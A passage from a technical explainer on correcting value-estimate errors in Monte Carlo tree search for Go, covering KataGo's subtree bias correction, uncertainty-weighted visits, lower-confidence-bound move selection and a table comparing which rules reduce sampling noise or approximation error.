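Visit counts don't measure how wrong a network is, so KataGo estimates its network's errors from the search itself. According to KataGo's documentation of its methods, the same local sequence of moves appears in many branches of a Go search, and the network may misjudge it the same way each time. Once the search has explored the sequence deeply in one branch, KataGo can use the result to adjust the network's scores in the others.

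For each position with successors in the tree, KataGo compares the network's score with the average value that the search found below it:

$$e(s)=v(s)-\frac{\sum_a N(s,a)\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s,a)}.$$

It then groups positions that share the same last two move locations, the same player to have moved last and the same 5×5 pattern of stones around the last move. The pattern includes which stones are one move from capture, and the grouping also takes account of any point where the rule against repetition forbids a move. Within each group $G$, KataGo averages the errors, weighting each by $n^{0.8}$, where $n$ is the number of visits below the position. It subtracts 35% of that average $\bar e_G$ from the network's score of every position in the group:

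$$v'(s)=v(s)-0.35\,\bar e_G.$$

Suppose the network scores a position at +0.30, but 100 visits below it average −0.10. In another branch, it scores a position from the same group at +0.10, and ten visits below that one also average −0.10. The errors are 0.40 and 0.20, and their average is 0.37 because the position with more visits gets more weight. If the network then scores a new position in this group at +0.25, the search subtracts about a third of the average error and uses +0.12. The rest of the board can make each of these positions good or bad overall, but the network's error about the local sequence may be similar in all of them. The documentation suggests that this is why storing errors works better than older methods that stored the values of moves.

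The method leaves the selection formula unchanged and needs no extra network evaluations. KataGo's documentation puts the gain at 30 to 60 Elo points. The release notes for KataGo 1.8.0 give 20 to 50 points for searches of several thousand playouts, and the announcement *KataGo v1.7.0 is released* gives 20 to 60 across many networks and settings. A lead of 50 points means an expected score of about 57%. All three ranges are the developer's own estimates of playing strength, and they don't measure how much of the selection bias the method removes. KataGo 1.16.4 still used the method but stopped applying it to positions that follow a pass.

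The correction can only learn errors that the search has exposed. In the ring positions described earlier, the network makes the same mistake in the positions below until the capture appears, so the measured error stays near zero. An accurate score can also look too optimistic for the player to move, because the average below a position includes inferior moves. Subtracting only 35% of the measured error limits the damage from noise and this effect.

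KataGo's network also learns to predict its own error, measured as the squared difference between its current score and the values that searches give over the next few turns. The search counts an evaluation as less than one visit if its predicted error is high and as more than one if it is low. This reduces the influence of unreliable scores, such as those in the middle of a fight, but the prediction doesn't indicate whether a score is too high or too low. KataGo introduced this weighting together with an exploration constant that grows when the values below a position vary widely. The new version was about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous one, or 50 if the older version's constant was tuned first. The predictions matter most in positions unlike those in the training games, but they may also be least dependable there.

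### Choosing the final move by its lower bound

A program can also leave its values unchanged and correct only the choice of move at the root. It plays the move with the highest lower confidence bound, rather than the one with the highest average or the most visits. This bound is the average minus a margin that is wider for moves with fewer visits.

With a margin of two standard errors, the bounds for A and B in the table above are −0.12 and +0.10, so the program plays B, although A has the higher average. The rule can also choose a move that doesn't have the most visits. Suppose move C averages +0.10 over 400 playouts, while move D, which started to look good late in the search, averages +0.35 over 100. C's bound is 0.00 and D's is +0.15, so the program plays D.

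KataGo's *Releases* records that KataGo adopted the method in June 2019 from Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, for a "noticeable boost in match strength", but gives no figure. Version 1.8.0 fixed a bug that had kept the method from working on the move to which the network gave the highest probability, and the fix added perhaps 10 Elo points. Version 1.12.0 made the method smoother and extended it to moves with few visits, for a mild gain in short searches.

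The same idea can correct the reported value as well as the choice of move. Before introducing HAVER, Nguyen and colleagues prove that reporting the average of the move with the highest lower bound matches the oracle's error up to logarithmic factors, if the margins are wide enough.

When a network supplies the evaluations, though, the margin reflects only how much the evaluations below a move differ from one another. If they are all 0.3 too high, the average is also 0.3 too high, but the margin is no wider. The rule then scores the move higher as its visits increase.

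### Sampling noise or approximation error

The next table shows which errors each rule can reduce. An entry for approximation error is conditional when the rule needs information about the evaluator that the search cannot produce and the programmer must supply.

| Rule | Sampling noise | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Only if the scores allow for it | Only if the scores are accurate winning chances |
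| Error-minimizing minimax | Only through measured error rates | Only through measured error rates |
| Bayesian backup | Yes | Only if the variances include it |
| Weighted estimator, HAVER | Yes | No |
| KataGo's bias correction | Not its purpose | Yes, for errors that recur and that deeper search exposes |
| KataGo's uncertainty weighting | Not its purpose | Reduces the influence of scores with a high predicted error |
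| Lower-bound move choice | Yes, for the choice of move | Only the part that varies between positions below a move |

To use a Bayesian backup with a fixed network, a programmer would have to set each leaf's variance from the network's measured errors and keep that variance from shrinking when the search revisits the leaf. A network that predicts its own squared error, like KataGo's, could supply a separate variance for each position. The backup would still not account for correlations between siblings' errors. For two equal moves, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the last term of the formula to about a third of its value for independent errors.
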